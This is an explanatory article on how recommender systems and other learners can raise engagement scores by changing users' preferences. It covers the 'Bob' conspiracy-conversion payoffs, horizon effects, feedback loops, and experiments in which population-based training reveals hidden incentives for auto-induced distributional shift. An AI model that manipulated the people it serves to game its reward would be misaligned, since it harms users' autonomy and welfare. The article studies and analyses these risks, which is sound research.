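# Recommender systems that shift their users' preferences, and what they show about rewarding influence over other agents

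## Recommender systems and rewards for influencing others: the background

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large pool to show a person next. Recommenders choose social media posts, songs, films, news stories and advertisements. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, so it has to use the person's past behaviour to infer what they might want. Most recommenders learn to increase the clicks, likes, shares or viewing time that their choices produce.

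A system can raise those numbers by getting better at finding what a person already likes. It can also, at least in principle, raise them by changing what the person likes so that they become easier to please. In a closely related case from multi-agent learning, where several artificial agents learn side by side, some designers reward an agent directly for its effect on what the other agents do.

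### From a pool of items to a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough filter cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate, and the top scorers go into the feed. Many systems finish by comparing the items with one another, so that the user does not get ten videos on the same topic.

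Most of the personalisation comes from the score, which is typically a weighted combination of predicted responses, such as how likely the user is to click, share or keep watching, and other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Whoever sets the weights decides what the feed favours. For example, if a click counts 1 and a share counts 5 (invented numbers), an item with a 20% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.25. An item with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.30, so it ranks higher.

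These responses are called engagement, meaning observable user behaviour that a recommender is trained to increase. Stray and colleagues add that designers choose engagement signals because they expect them to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation is loose, however. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to learn more about it, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. An explicit like is better evidence than a click that the person values something, but neither is the same as value.

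### Recommendation as a reinforcement-learning problem

Ranking by predicted response treats each recommendation as a separate prediction, whereas reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, treats recommendations as a sequence of choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formulate the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.

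Take a news app. The *state* is what the system has on record at a given moment, for instance how often users clicked on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. The *action* is the article, or bundle of articles, that the app shows next. The *reward* is a number computed from engagement, say 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

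r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

*Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), like most of this literature, treats the recommender as the agent and the users as the environment, a term reinforcement learning also applies to a maze or a game board. Any change in a person who reads an article appears in the model only through the transition probabilities. If the article makes the person more interested in the topic, the model represents this as a move to a state in which certain clicks are more likely.

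### Myopic and long-horizon training

Myopic training counts only the current step's reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Long-horizon training counts the sum of rewards over many steps. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) gives a compact model of the difference, in which a recommender has two kinds of item, "chocolate" and "kale". Chocolate draws more immediate engagement than kale, but it lowers the user's satisfaction while kale raises it, and a satisfied user engages more in the long run.

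In an invented example, satisfaction starts at zero. A chocolate earns ten minutes of viewing plus the current satisfaction, then lowers satisfaction by one. A kale earns eight minutes plus the current satisfaction, then raises it by one. Chocolate always earns two minutes more at the current step, so a myopic recommender serves it ten times in a row and collects 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 minutes. Ten kales collect 8 + 9 + … + 17 = 125. Nine kales and a final chocolate collect 127, the most possible in ten steps, because lowering satisfaction on the last step doesn't reduce any later viewing.

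In the original model, satisfaction also fades over time, and the best choice is kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is above a certain point. Mladenov and colleagues found that adding noise made the long-run values of the two items almost indistinguishable over a wide range of satisfaction levels, which makes it hard for a long-horizon learner to tell which item is better.

In this example, long-horizon training is better for the user because the patient recommender leaves them more satisfied. But the arithmetic would be the same if the changing quantity were the strength of the user's taste for celebrity gossip instead of their satisfaction. If one kind of item strengthened that taste, the same optimiser would serve that item for the same reason.

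Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wrote that recommender policies had traditionally been myopic but that optimising long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, was a growing trend. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), a team of engineers at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, give a more mixed picture in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Their ideal objective is fully long-horizon. It is the expected discounted sum, over time, of whether the user returns or stays active within a set window. The expectation is over histories that the policy and the user's own dynamics produce together, so any lasting effect of the policy on the user counts towards the score.

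They do not optimise this objective directly. Returns are sparse and delayed, and it is hard to credit one to a particular recommendation. Reinforcement learning in production also needs a great deal of interaction data and has to choose among an enormous number of possible actions. So the team looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later return. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% rose to three or more active days in each of the next two, and the team examined what preceded that rise. It was associated with saving images and following a chain from one image to related ones, but not with light browsing across many categories once they controlled for how much a user had seen. They then rewarded recommendations for the deeper behaviour that came later in the same visit, and reported gains in engagement and retention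 from online A/B tests, which compare randomly assigned groups of users. They acknowledge that the link between deep sessions and faster return is observational. Their system falls between the two kinds of training, since its rewards count behaviour beyond the next click but mostly not beyond the end of the session.

### Preference as a hidden variable

In this literature, a preference is an unobserved quantity inside a person that drives what they choose at a given moment, rather than something they can report, as in ordinary speech. Carroll and colleagues give each user a list of numbers, u, and each item a matching list, x. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the value the user gets from the item. The list u is indexed by time because the user's next internal state depends on the present one and on what the recommender shows now. A preference shift is a change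 in u, or more loosely in what a person wants or tends to choose. The shift is "induced" when the recommender's actions caused it.

A platform cannot log u, only what the system showed and what the user picked. To infer preferences from these picks, researchers need a choice model, which gives the probability of each pick for any given preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a common one, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to e raised to the power β times the item's value, with an adjustment for how prevalent the item is on the screen. The number β measures how reliably the user picks the higher-valued item.

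Suppose a screen offers one politics article and one cooking article, equally prominent, and a user picks politics 88% of the time. The user might value politics 2 units more than cooking and have a β of 1, or value it only 1 unit more and have a β of 2. Without an assumption about β, we can't tell whether the user has a stronger preference or chooses more consistently. Carroll and colleagues concede that they have to assume the choice model and argue that the problem is close to unsolvable without some assumption of this kind. In their simulations, a moderately wrong choice model still gave usable estimates. It also predicted the users' choices less well, which would give an engineer some warning.

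Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the same gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet an article on federal politics will do better with Alice. They therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests to their causal model. Recommendations can influence this variable, which in turn influences what the user does next.

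The word "preference" has several meanings in this work. Kasirzadeh and Evans use preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues admit that a variable for momentary choice does not capture long-term preferences well. Surveys are of limited help, because someone still has to interpret the answers through a model. Clicks can also change just because a person has new information. Someone who discovers a new channel and starts watching it may want the same things as before.

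### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, did much to spread the worry that recommenders might gain by changing this hidden variable. Carroll and colleagues also credit an earlier paper by Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), but most later work starts from a page in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) about the algorithms that select content on social media. Designers typically build these algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell writes that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on.

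Russell argues that a system that can predict what a user will click on can bring in more revenue by showing that user items that get clicks. He says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. He concludes that an algorithm that learns to act on its environment to raise its reward will learn to act on "the user's mind", because the mind is the environment. He lists several consequences, including a resurgence of fascism and the weakening of democracies around the world.

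Russell's argument shows what an optimiser would stand to gain, given that predictable users click more and that content can make users predictable. It doesn't show that existing systems had found this strategy by 2019, let alone that they had caused political change on such a scale, and he offers no measurements in the passage. He also doesn't specify the training horizon. Strictly, click-through counts only clicks on the item in front of the user now, so a system that maximises it gains nothing from the user's tastes next month. The algorithm Russell describes has to count later clicks as well. Myopic recommenders can still shift their users' preferences, as Carroll and colleagues note, but they aren't rewarded for doing so. Researchers use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a learner's input data that its own behaviour causes.

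In a 2021 post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell says but doubted that existing ones did. The contributor argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so might be swamped by noise and by the much easier gain from matching people's existing tastes. Someone replied that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, using an algorithm that does some planning ahead, but could not tell whether a myopic algorithm would have worked as well. The contributor's doubt is reasonable, and reasoning about incentives can't settle it because it concerns the size of the effects.

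### Paying for influence itself

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in a shared world, each with its own reward, and they often fail to coordinate. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a remedy now known as the influence reward. In addition to its task reward, an agent receives a bonus for the causal effect of its actions on other agents' actions. The first agent compares how another agent is likely to act, given what the first agent did, with how the other agent would probably have acted had the first agent done something else, and the bonus increases with the difference.

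A recommender is a single-agent version of this arrangement. It acts, users choose in response, and its reward depends on their choices. Only the recommender learns, which makes the case easier to study, and the model treats users as part of the environment. In a multi-agent game, every agent has its own score, so an observer can check whether influence left an agent better or worse off. The standard recommender model has no score for the user, only one for the engagement the recommender collects.

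The main difference is that a recommender is rewarded for engagement, with influence at most a means to it, whereas the influence reward is given for changing another agent's behaviour, whether or not anyone benefits. If showing people what they already like gets the most clicks, training gives the recommender no incentive to change them. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the environment and on how designers balance the influence reward against the task reward.

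The following sections explain how a change in users' preferences can raise an engagement score, then review the evidence, from small simulations to experiments on real platforms and chat assistants. They then describe the proposed remedies, which are penalties on the shifts a recommender causes and training objectives that remove its incentive to cause them. The last part returns to agents that earn rewards for influencing one another and discusses how much of the recommender case applies to them.

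## Why changing a user's preferences can raise an engagement score

An engagement score adds up a person's responses over days or months, but the total doesn't show whether their preferences changed during that time. A click on a true-crime podcast counts the same whether the person has always loved the genre or acquired the taste last month because the app kept recommending it. Since the score depends on the user's responses, a system can raise it by changing what the user likes.

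Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It keeps the ordinary process's actions and its states, which here describe only the outside world, and adds a set Θ of possible cognitive states of the person. Two other parts change:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, given where both are now and what the system does
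- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for a step, with a separate reward function for each θ

A person's cognitive state is everything inside them that affects how they rate the system's actions, including beliefs, moods and preferences. The term is broad because current methods that use behaviour to learn what people want can't reliably tell these things apart. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward for each step, but a DR-MDP can have several, one for each cognitive state the person might be in. For example, a horoscope at the top of the feed might have a reward of 0 for a sceptic and 1 for a believer, and the sceptic may become a believer.

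Someone therefore has to choose whose rating counts. Under the real-time reward, the person rates each step as they are at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, the system tries to maximise the expected value of

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. (The paper also considers seven other objectives, which bear on the choice of remedy.)

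Recommenders that use reinforcement learning maximise something close to the real-time reward, even if nobody decides that they should. A click at step t reflects the user's preferences at that step. The log records it as a reward, and the training objective adds it to the rewards from other steps. The designer doesn't have to represent the preferences θ anywhere, because a policy that does well over many steps has to fit the way users change.

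The match is exact only under idealised conditions. The logged history must reveal enough about each user's state, users in the same state must change in the same way, and training must cover the states users will actually be in. Where these conditions fail, the learned reward mixes the preferences of different users, and of the same user at different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues expect that some incentive to influence users would remain in a form that is harder to analyse, but their argument is informal.

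### The conspiracy example, step by step

Bob uses a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed him the content and his original self if it did nothing. Bob's two selves rate the system's actions as follows.

| Who is rating | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

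The paper's main text gives the two ratings for conspiracy content. The ratings for doing nothing come from an appendix example that Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to the one in the main text.

Suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy content at every step. He starts with his original preferences and rates the first item −100. By the second step his preferences have changed, and he rates that item and every later one 100. His ratings total 100H − 200 over H steps, compared with 10H if the system never shows him the content.

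| Horizon | Never show it | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob pays from the third step onwards, and no mixture of the two plans beats the better one. Discounting gives a similar answer. With a discount factor γ and no final step, always showing the content wins once γ is above 0.55. (One table in the paper's appendix lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, which can't be right for these payoffs.)

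The result depends on how converted Bob rates the content. If he also rated it at −100, converting him would not raise the total engagement score over any horizon. So the incentive exists only if the content can change the person's preferences and the changed person then responds well enough to make up for the score lost while changing them.

Original Bob wouldn't want the system to show him this content even if he later became a conspiracy theorist, so he would rate ten steps of it at −1,000 and ten steps without it at 100. Converted Bob would rate the same two plans at 1,000 and −1,000. No policy is best by both sets of ratings. The real-time reward avoids this conflict by scoring each step according to Bob's preferences at that step, which gives the system an incentive to influence those preferences.

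Converting Bob gives him one bad step and then happiness ever after. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that calling this the best outcome, even if the numbers are right, relies on two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is a sum over moments, and that two selves' ratings are on a common scale. Changing the example so that original Bob objects more strongly as the horizon grows would keep conversion from ever scoring higher, but converted Bob could then raise his ratings in response, and this could go on without end.

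Influence is harder to defend in another of their examples. The original person rates doing nothing at 5 and the influencing action at 0, while the changed person rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing. But over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, and influencing the person at every step except the last scores 185. The whole gain comes from the changed person rating both actions higher. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider whether a system should change people so that they rate everything higher, and they favor respecting a preference that both selves share.

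The platform counts every click as 1, whoever makes it, so clicks from before and after a user's preferences change are on the same scale. But we can learn very little from this about whether the user is better off after the change.

We also can't tell from the payoffs whether a change is bad. In the appendix example with the same numbers, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it once she is energised. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of this nudge, although the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

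### Where the extra engagement comes from

The payoffs in Bob's case are assumed, but for a real recommender we need a reason to expect users to click more after their preferences change.

One possible reason is that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, as Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 work on preference shifts. If someone watches five bell-ringing videos a day on a platform that has fifty good ones, the recommender runs out after ten days. It would not run out if the same person came to like football.

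They also suggest that a strong taste brings more engagement than a neutral one. In their model of preferences from section 1, a user with 0.5 for politics and 0.5 for cooking gets a value of 0.5 from an article purely about politics, while a user with 1 for politics and 0 for cooking gets 1. Both users have the same total interest, but the politics enthusiast is worth twice as much to a recommender that can always find another politics article.

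Making a user more predictable, as in Russell's argument, can raise engagement even if the user's tastes get no stronger. Suppose a user wants politics on some days and cooking on others, with no pattern. A recommender that has to guess will be right about half the time. If the user settled on either topic, the recommender would be right every day, even though the user would want no more content than before.

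An engagement score can also go up because less engaged users leave. Suppose half of a platform's users click on 40% of what they see and the other half on 10%, for an average of 25%. If the second half quits, the average rises to 40%. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the aggregate data would look as though users had become keener. This only helps a system whose score is an average over the remaining users, since a system that counts total clicks loses the clicks of everyone who leaves.

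These are reasons to think that a gain is possible, but they don't show how large it would be. Carroll and colleagues mention supply and strength of taste as examples but don't measure either.

### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove that the pattern in Bob's case holds more generally, under some strong assumptions. They assume that the person has two cognitive states, an original one (θ₀) and a changed one (θ₁), and starts in θ₀. The world has a finite number of states, and nothing in it happens by chance. The person changes only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

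The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π collects in the limit, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₁ be the world state immediately after the influencing action. The theorem says that if there is a policy π such that

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises the real-time reward changes the person. In words, if the changed person can yield more per step in the long run than the original person ever could, a patient enough optimiser will change them.

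In the proof, moving the person into the changed state takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. After that, the system earns on average over ε more per step than it could have earned from the original person, so over a long enough horizon the total gain exceeds the initial loss.

Changing a user's taste can take a very long time to raise total engagement. Suppose a platform loses 30 clicks because the user is less interested at first, and then gains one extra click every ten days. The platform needs 300 days to recover the lost clicks, so a system that optimises over a week or a quarter would not gain clicks by changing the user's taste.

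The assumptions also don't fit real people well, who have more than two states of mind, respond unpredictably and often drift back to old tastes. Drifting back matters most, because the system then has to keep giving up some engagement to maintain the change. Even Bob falls outside the theorem, because he reverts to his original self whenever the system does nothing. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so influence can still raise total engagement when that condition isn't met.

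Finally, the theorem is about the best policy, which training may not find. Most reinforcement-learning recommenders train on logs of past interactions or on simulated users modelled on those logs. A slow change in taste would have to be detectable in the logs before training could exploit it, and section 1 described how easily noise can hide such long-run effects.

### What changing the horizon does

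Some researchers recommended that designers keep the horizon short. Others gave examples in which a system that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to influence people, and one suggested that a longer horizon could remove certain incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

Shortening the horizon rules out some kinds of influence. If it takes N steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to wear down their resistance to a bad one, a system trained on episodes shorter than N steps never completes the process.

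The horizon also determines whether influencing a user raises the total score. The system can convert Bob in a single step, but it receives a rating of −100 for doing so and does not gain overall until the third step.

The remaining effect works in the other direction, because a recommender with a short horizon can overlook engagement that it will lose later by influencing users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which gets more engagement than real news today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives clickbait 3 clicks and news 2, while a disillusioned user gives news 1 click and clickbait none. Serving clickbait once makes the user permanently disillusioned. Over ten steps, a myopic recommender serves clickbait first and then news, and collects 3 + 9 = 12 clicks. A recommender that plans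 all ten steps serves news nine times and clickbait last, and collects 18 + 3 = 21.

The clickbait at the end is like the chocolate in the earlier example, because the damage falls outside the period that counts. It disappears if the system replans at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, because the step it is about to take is then never the last one in its plan. The short horizon is worse here for both the user and the platform, and YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

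A real system may be able to influence its users in several ways, and a horizon that removes one kind of influence can introduce another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can serve clickbait or encourage addictive use. A one-step system can use clickbait, but building a habit takes time. If a designer lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, addiction may become the best strategy, and shortening the horizon again may bring the clickbait back.

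Lengthening the horizon can create an incentive for one kind of influence and then remove it. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time, much as a new enthusiasm might fade. With a horizon of one step, the person can't yet change. Influence is possible from two steps, but it gives a higher total reward than doing nothing only at horizons of six to fifteen steps. A designer who tested the system only at horizons of five and twenty steps would miss the incentive to influence the person.

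It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender might predict how long the user will keep watching for the rest of the session if shown each candidate video, then show the video with the highest prediction. Engineers would usually call this system myopic, because it makes one choice at a time and does no planning. But the company keeps retraining the predictor on sessions that the recommender has shaped. Each round of retraining estimates the long-run value of an action under the current policy, and the newly deployed recommender picks the action with the highest estimate. Repeating these two steps is policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that leads to the best policy over the whole session.

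Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove this under assumptions that look mild, but they note that practice may differ because accurate estimates are hard to get, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results. They advise treating the effective horizon as the longest one in any metric that the system optimises. By that standard, the Pinterest system in section 1 has a horizon of about one session, because it rewards behaviour later in the same visit.

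### Feedback loops without planning

A recommender whose metric really does end with the next click would never show Bob his first conspiracy item, which scores −100, because any later gain wouldn't count. It can shift a user's preferences only through a series of items that are each the highest-scoring choice when shown.

Suppose that a user clicks on 31% of politics items and 30% of cooking items, and that each item shown on a topic raises the chance of a click on that topic by 2 percentage points, up to a ceiling of 90%. A myopic recommender shows whichever item is most likely to be clicked next, so it starts with politics. That raises the politics figure to 33%, so it shows politics again. After thirty items the user clicks on 90% of politics items and still clicks on 30% of cooking items, so engagement has almost tripled. If the system had begun with a slightly wrong estimate and picked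 cooking, the user would have ended up clicking on 90% of cooking items instead.

Jiang and colleagues studied such loops mathematically in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a user's interest, which may go up or down, and "filter bubble" only for the recommender's selection of limited content to show. In the example above, the filter bubble is the run of thirty politics items and the echo chamber is the rise from 31% to 90%. Using several models of how interest responds to exposure, they identified conditions under which it degenerates, which roughly means that it keeps moving away from where it started. They then examined what the recommender contributes.

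*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) discusses a remedy proposed in earlier work, which slows the degeneration by exploring at random and drawing on a large pool of candidate items. Both parts matter in the example. If the system chose at random half the time, but between only two topics, politics would still fill three-quarters of the feed. With a hundred topics, politics would fill about half, and the user's interest in it would climb about half as fast as without exploration.

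The 2020 paper is about collaborative filtering, which recommends to each person what similar people liked. Almost all large production systems use it in some form. Comparing people with others who share their preferences adds its own feedback loop, because the recommendations become more homogeneous.

Carroll and colleagues cite work by Jiang's group and simulations by Chaney and colleagues (2018) and Mansoury and colleagues (2020) as evidence that keeping a recommender myopic doesn't stop it from influencing users in systematically undesirable ways. In their own later simulation, a myopic recommender still drove its users' preferences towards a single spot, though to a lesser degree than one that used reinforcement learning.

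All of these users are simulated or theoretical. Chaney, Mansoury, Jiang and their colleagues wrote the rules for how their users respond to exposure, and Carroll and colleagues took theirs from an earlier model of preference change. The results show that loops arise if people's interests respond to exposure in roughly these ways, but not whether they do. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2019 that experimental work on echo chambers and filter bubbles had produced conflicting results.

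## Learners that change their own data: the 2020 experiments

Myopic training doesn't reward a recommender for changing its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used two very small tests and a simulated news site to study whether this protection holds when engineers change the training procedure but not the reward.

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. Other shifts would happen without the learner, as when a crash-prediction system trained on summer driving is used on snowy winter roads. Much of machine learning theory rules out both kinds of shift by treating every data point as an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

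For a recommender, ADS takes two forms. Covariate shift is a change in who uses the service. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in what a given user wants. Krueger and colleagues point to the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a false story once find it more believable the next time, and presumably more interesting too. In the previous section's examples, the departure of less engaged users is covariate shift, and Bob's conversion is concept shift.

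ADS can be helpful or harmful. If a collision alert works, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, so the system makes its own prediction false, as its designers hoped. In a medical example, a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthmatic patients, but only because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. Had doctors relied on the model and treated these patients less aggressively, they would have raised the risk it was predicting.

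Other researchers study the same phenomenon under other names. Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) is about performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the population it predicts. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for a shift in the environment or the reward that a deployed policy causes, for instance because people and institutions adapt to it. Krueger and colleagues asked the narrower question of when a learner starts using such a shift to raise its own score.

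### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

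If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive the unpredictable users away. A myopic algorithm hides this incentive because training never connects a recommendation with its effect on the later audience. Adding a procedure that compares several recommenders over time may reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, because learning which articles drive people away can be very hard, and improving the predictions is much easier.

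Machine learning already relies on hidden incentives. A model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, so researchers keep the test data out of training. The incentive to memorise remains, but the model cannot act on it.

Myopic recommenders can still shift tastes by accident, so hiding the incentive to do so doesn't forbid the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues generally prefer hiding the incentive to giving a system an incentive to keep tastes as they are, because such a system would have an incentive to prevent good arguments or new evidence from changing someone's mind.

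It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner that ignores it may just be too weak, undertrained or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In each test, a learner can improve its score in an intended way or by causing ADS, and it fails if it causes ADS.

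### The prediction test

The supervised-learning test has no inputs. At each step the learner outputs ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, its predictions of two random targets, y₁ and y₂. Both targets have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ² when the state, s, is 1 and zero when s is 0. The learner can't observe s. The next state is 0 if ŷ₂ is greater than 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for the present step is zero for both targets. The expected squared error on y₂ is 1 + ŷ₂², so raising ŷ₂ from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25. It also fixes y₁ at exactly zero on the next step, which removes an expected error of σ². If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts (0, 0) has a total expected error of 2 per step. A learner that holds ŷ₂ just above 0.5 predicts y₂ less well but makes y₁ predictable, which lowers the total to about 1.25.

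Ordinary training passes this test. Gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the current error. For ŷ₂, that direction is on average towards zero. The lower error on y₁ comes one step later and is not included in the calculation.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays against its own previous action:

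| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in either row, but it also moves the agent to the upper row for the next step, where every payoff is 1 lower. An agent that has just cooperated and then defects ten times in a row gets a total of 1/2 − 9/2 = −4. If it cooperates all ten times instead, it gets 0.

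The designers want a myopic agent here, so an agent that always defects passes the test. Cooperating in this game means giving up some reward now to improve the conditions for earning later rewards. A recommender that did the same would give up clicks today to make its users easier to get clicks from tomorrow.

Krueger and colleagues used an agent that can't observe its own last action and has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it, and set the discount factor to zero. These agents learned to defect, which is the correct behavior with that discount factor.

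Agents that cooperate more often earn more reward per step in the long run. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, its expected reward per step is p − p/2 − 1/2, or (p − 1)/2, since having cooperated on the previous step adds 1 and cooperating now subtracts 1/2. REINFORCE still pushes towards defection because it compares actions at a given step, but comparing whole agents by their average reward would favour the cooperators.

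### How selection among learners reveals the incentive

Population-based training (PBT), which engineers use to find good settings automatically, trains many learners in parallel. Each learns by its ordinary method, which Krueger and colleagues call the inner loop. Every T steps, an outer loop scores all the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and then makes small random changes to all the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn. The copies include what the learners have learned as well as their settings, so the outer loop can select directly for behaviour that causes ADS.

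Krueger and colleagues added PBT to both tests and changed nothing else. The inner learners were still myopic, and the outer loop scored each one only on the last step of the interval. The ordinary algorithms had almost never failed, but learners trained with PBT in large populations often did. Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and as the interval got shorter.

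Longer horizons explain part of this. If T is ten steps, a learner's score on the tenth step depends on what it did on the ninth, and this effect influences selection in the outer loop although the inner loop doesn't optimize for it. But PBT also produced cooperation when T was 1, where the outer loop's horizon is no longer than the learner's.

Krueger and colleagues suggest that the cause is a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated at the last step too, so it is probably in the better row of the table. They give an example with five learners, T = 1 and no inner loop. All five cooperate and score 0. Learner A switches to defection and scores 1/2, and PBT copies A over B, so B now defects too. At the next step B scores 1/2 because the last action in its environment was to cooperate, but A scores −1/2 because its own last action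 was a defection. PBT then copies B over A, which makes no difference because both already defect.

Krueger and colleagues say that the cycle then repeats. Under their payoffs, though, both defectors score −1/2 at the following step and the three cooperators score 0, so PBT starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. If no others switch, all five are cooperating again a few steps later. Each new defector profits for only one step before its score drops, which is too short a time for defection to take over.

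To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE but maximised the sum of the last T rewards. The new loop revealed the incentive only when T was greater than 1, which fits the longer-horizon explanation and shows that the problem isn't limited to PBT.

A company could get a similar effect without PBT. Suppose it trains several myopic recommenders, gives each its own group of users for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks in the final week. This is an outer loop with an interval of a month, and it would favor a recommender that had made its users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case. With a handful of candidates and one round of selection, the pressure would be far weaker than in their tests, where the outer loop could overwrite a fifth of the population at every step and each agent had a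 single number to learn.

### Q-learning without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also tested the explanation by correlation, using Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates how good each action is and mostly takes the action with the higher estimate. In their version, the estimate was the average reward the action had earned so far, and it didn't count rewards from later steps. The agent picked at random on 10% of steps.

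If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would learn to defect. But the averages combine periods in which the agent mostly cooperated with periods in which it mostly defected. Most of the recorded cooperations therefore followed another cooperation and had a reward of 0, while most of the recorded defections followed another defection and had a reward of −1/2. As a result, the averages can favour cooperation even though defecting gives a higher reward at every step. REINFORCE passed because it keeps no such averages.

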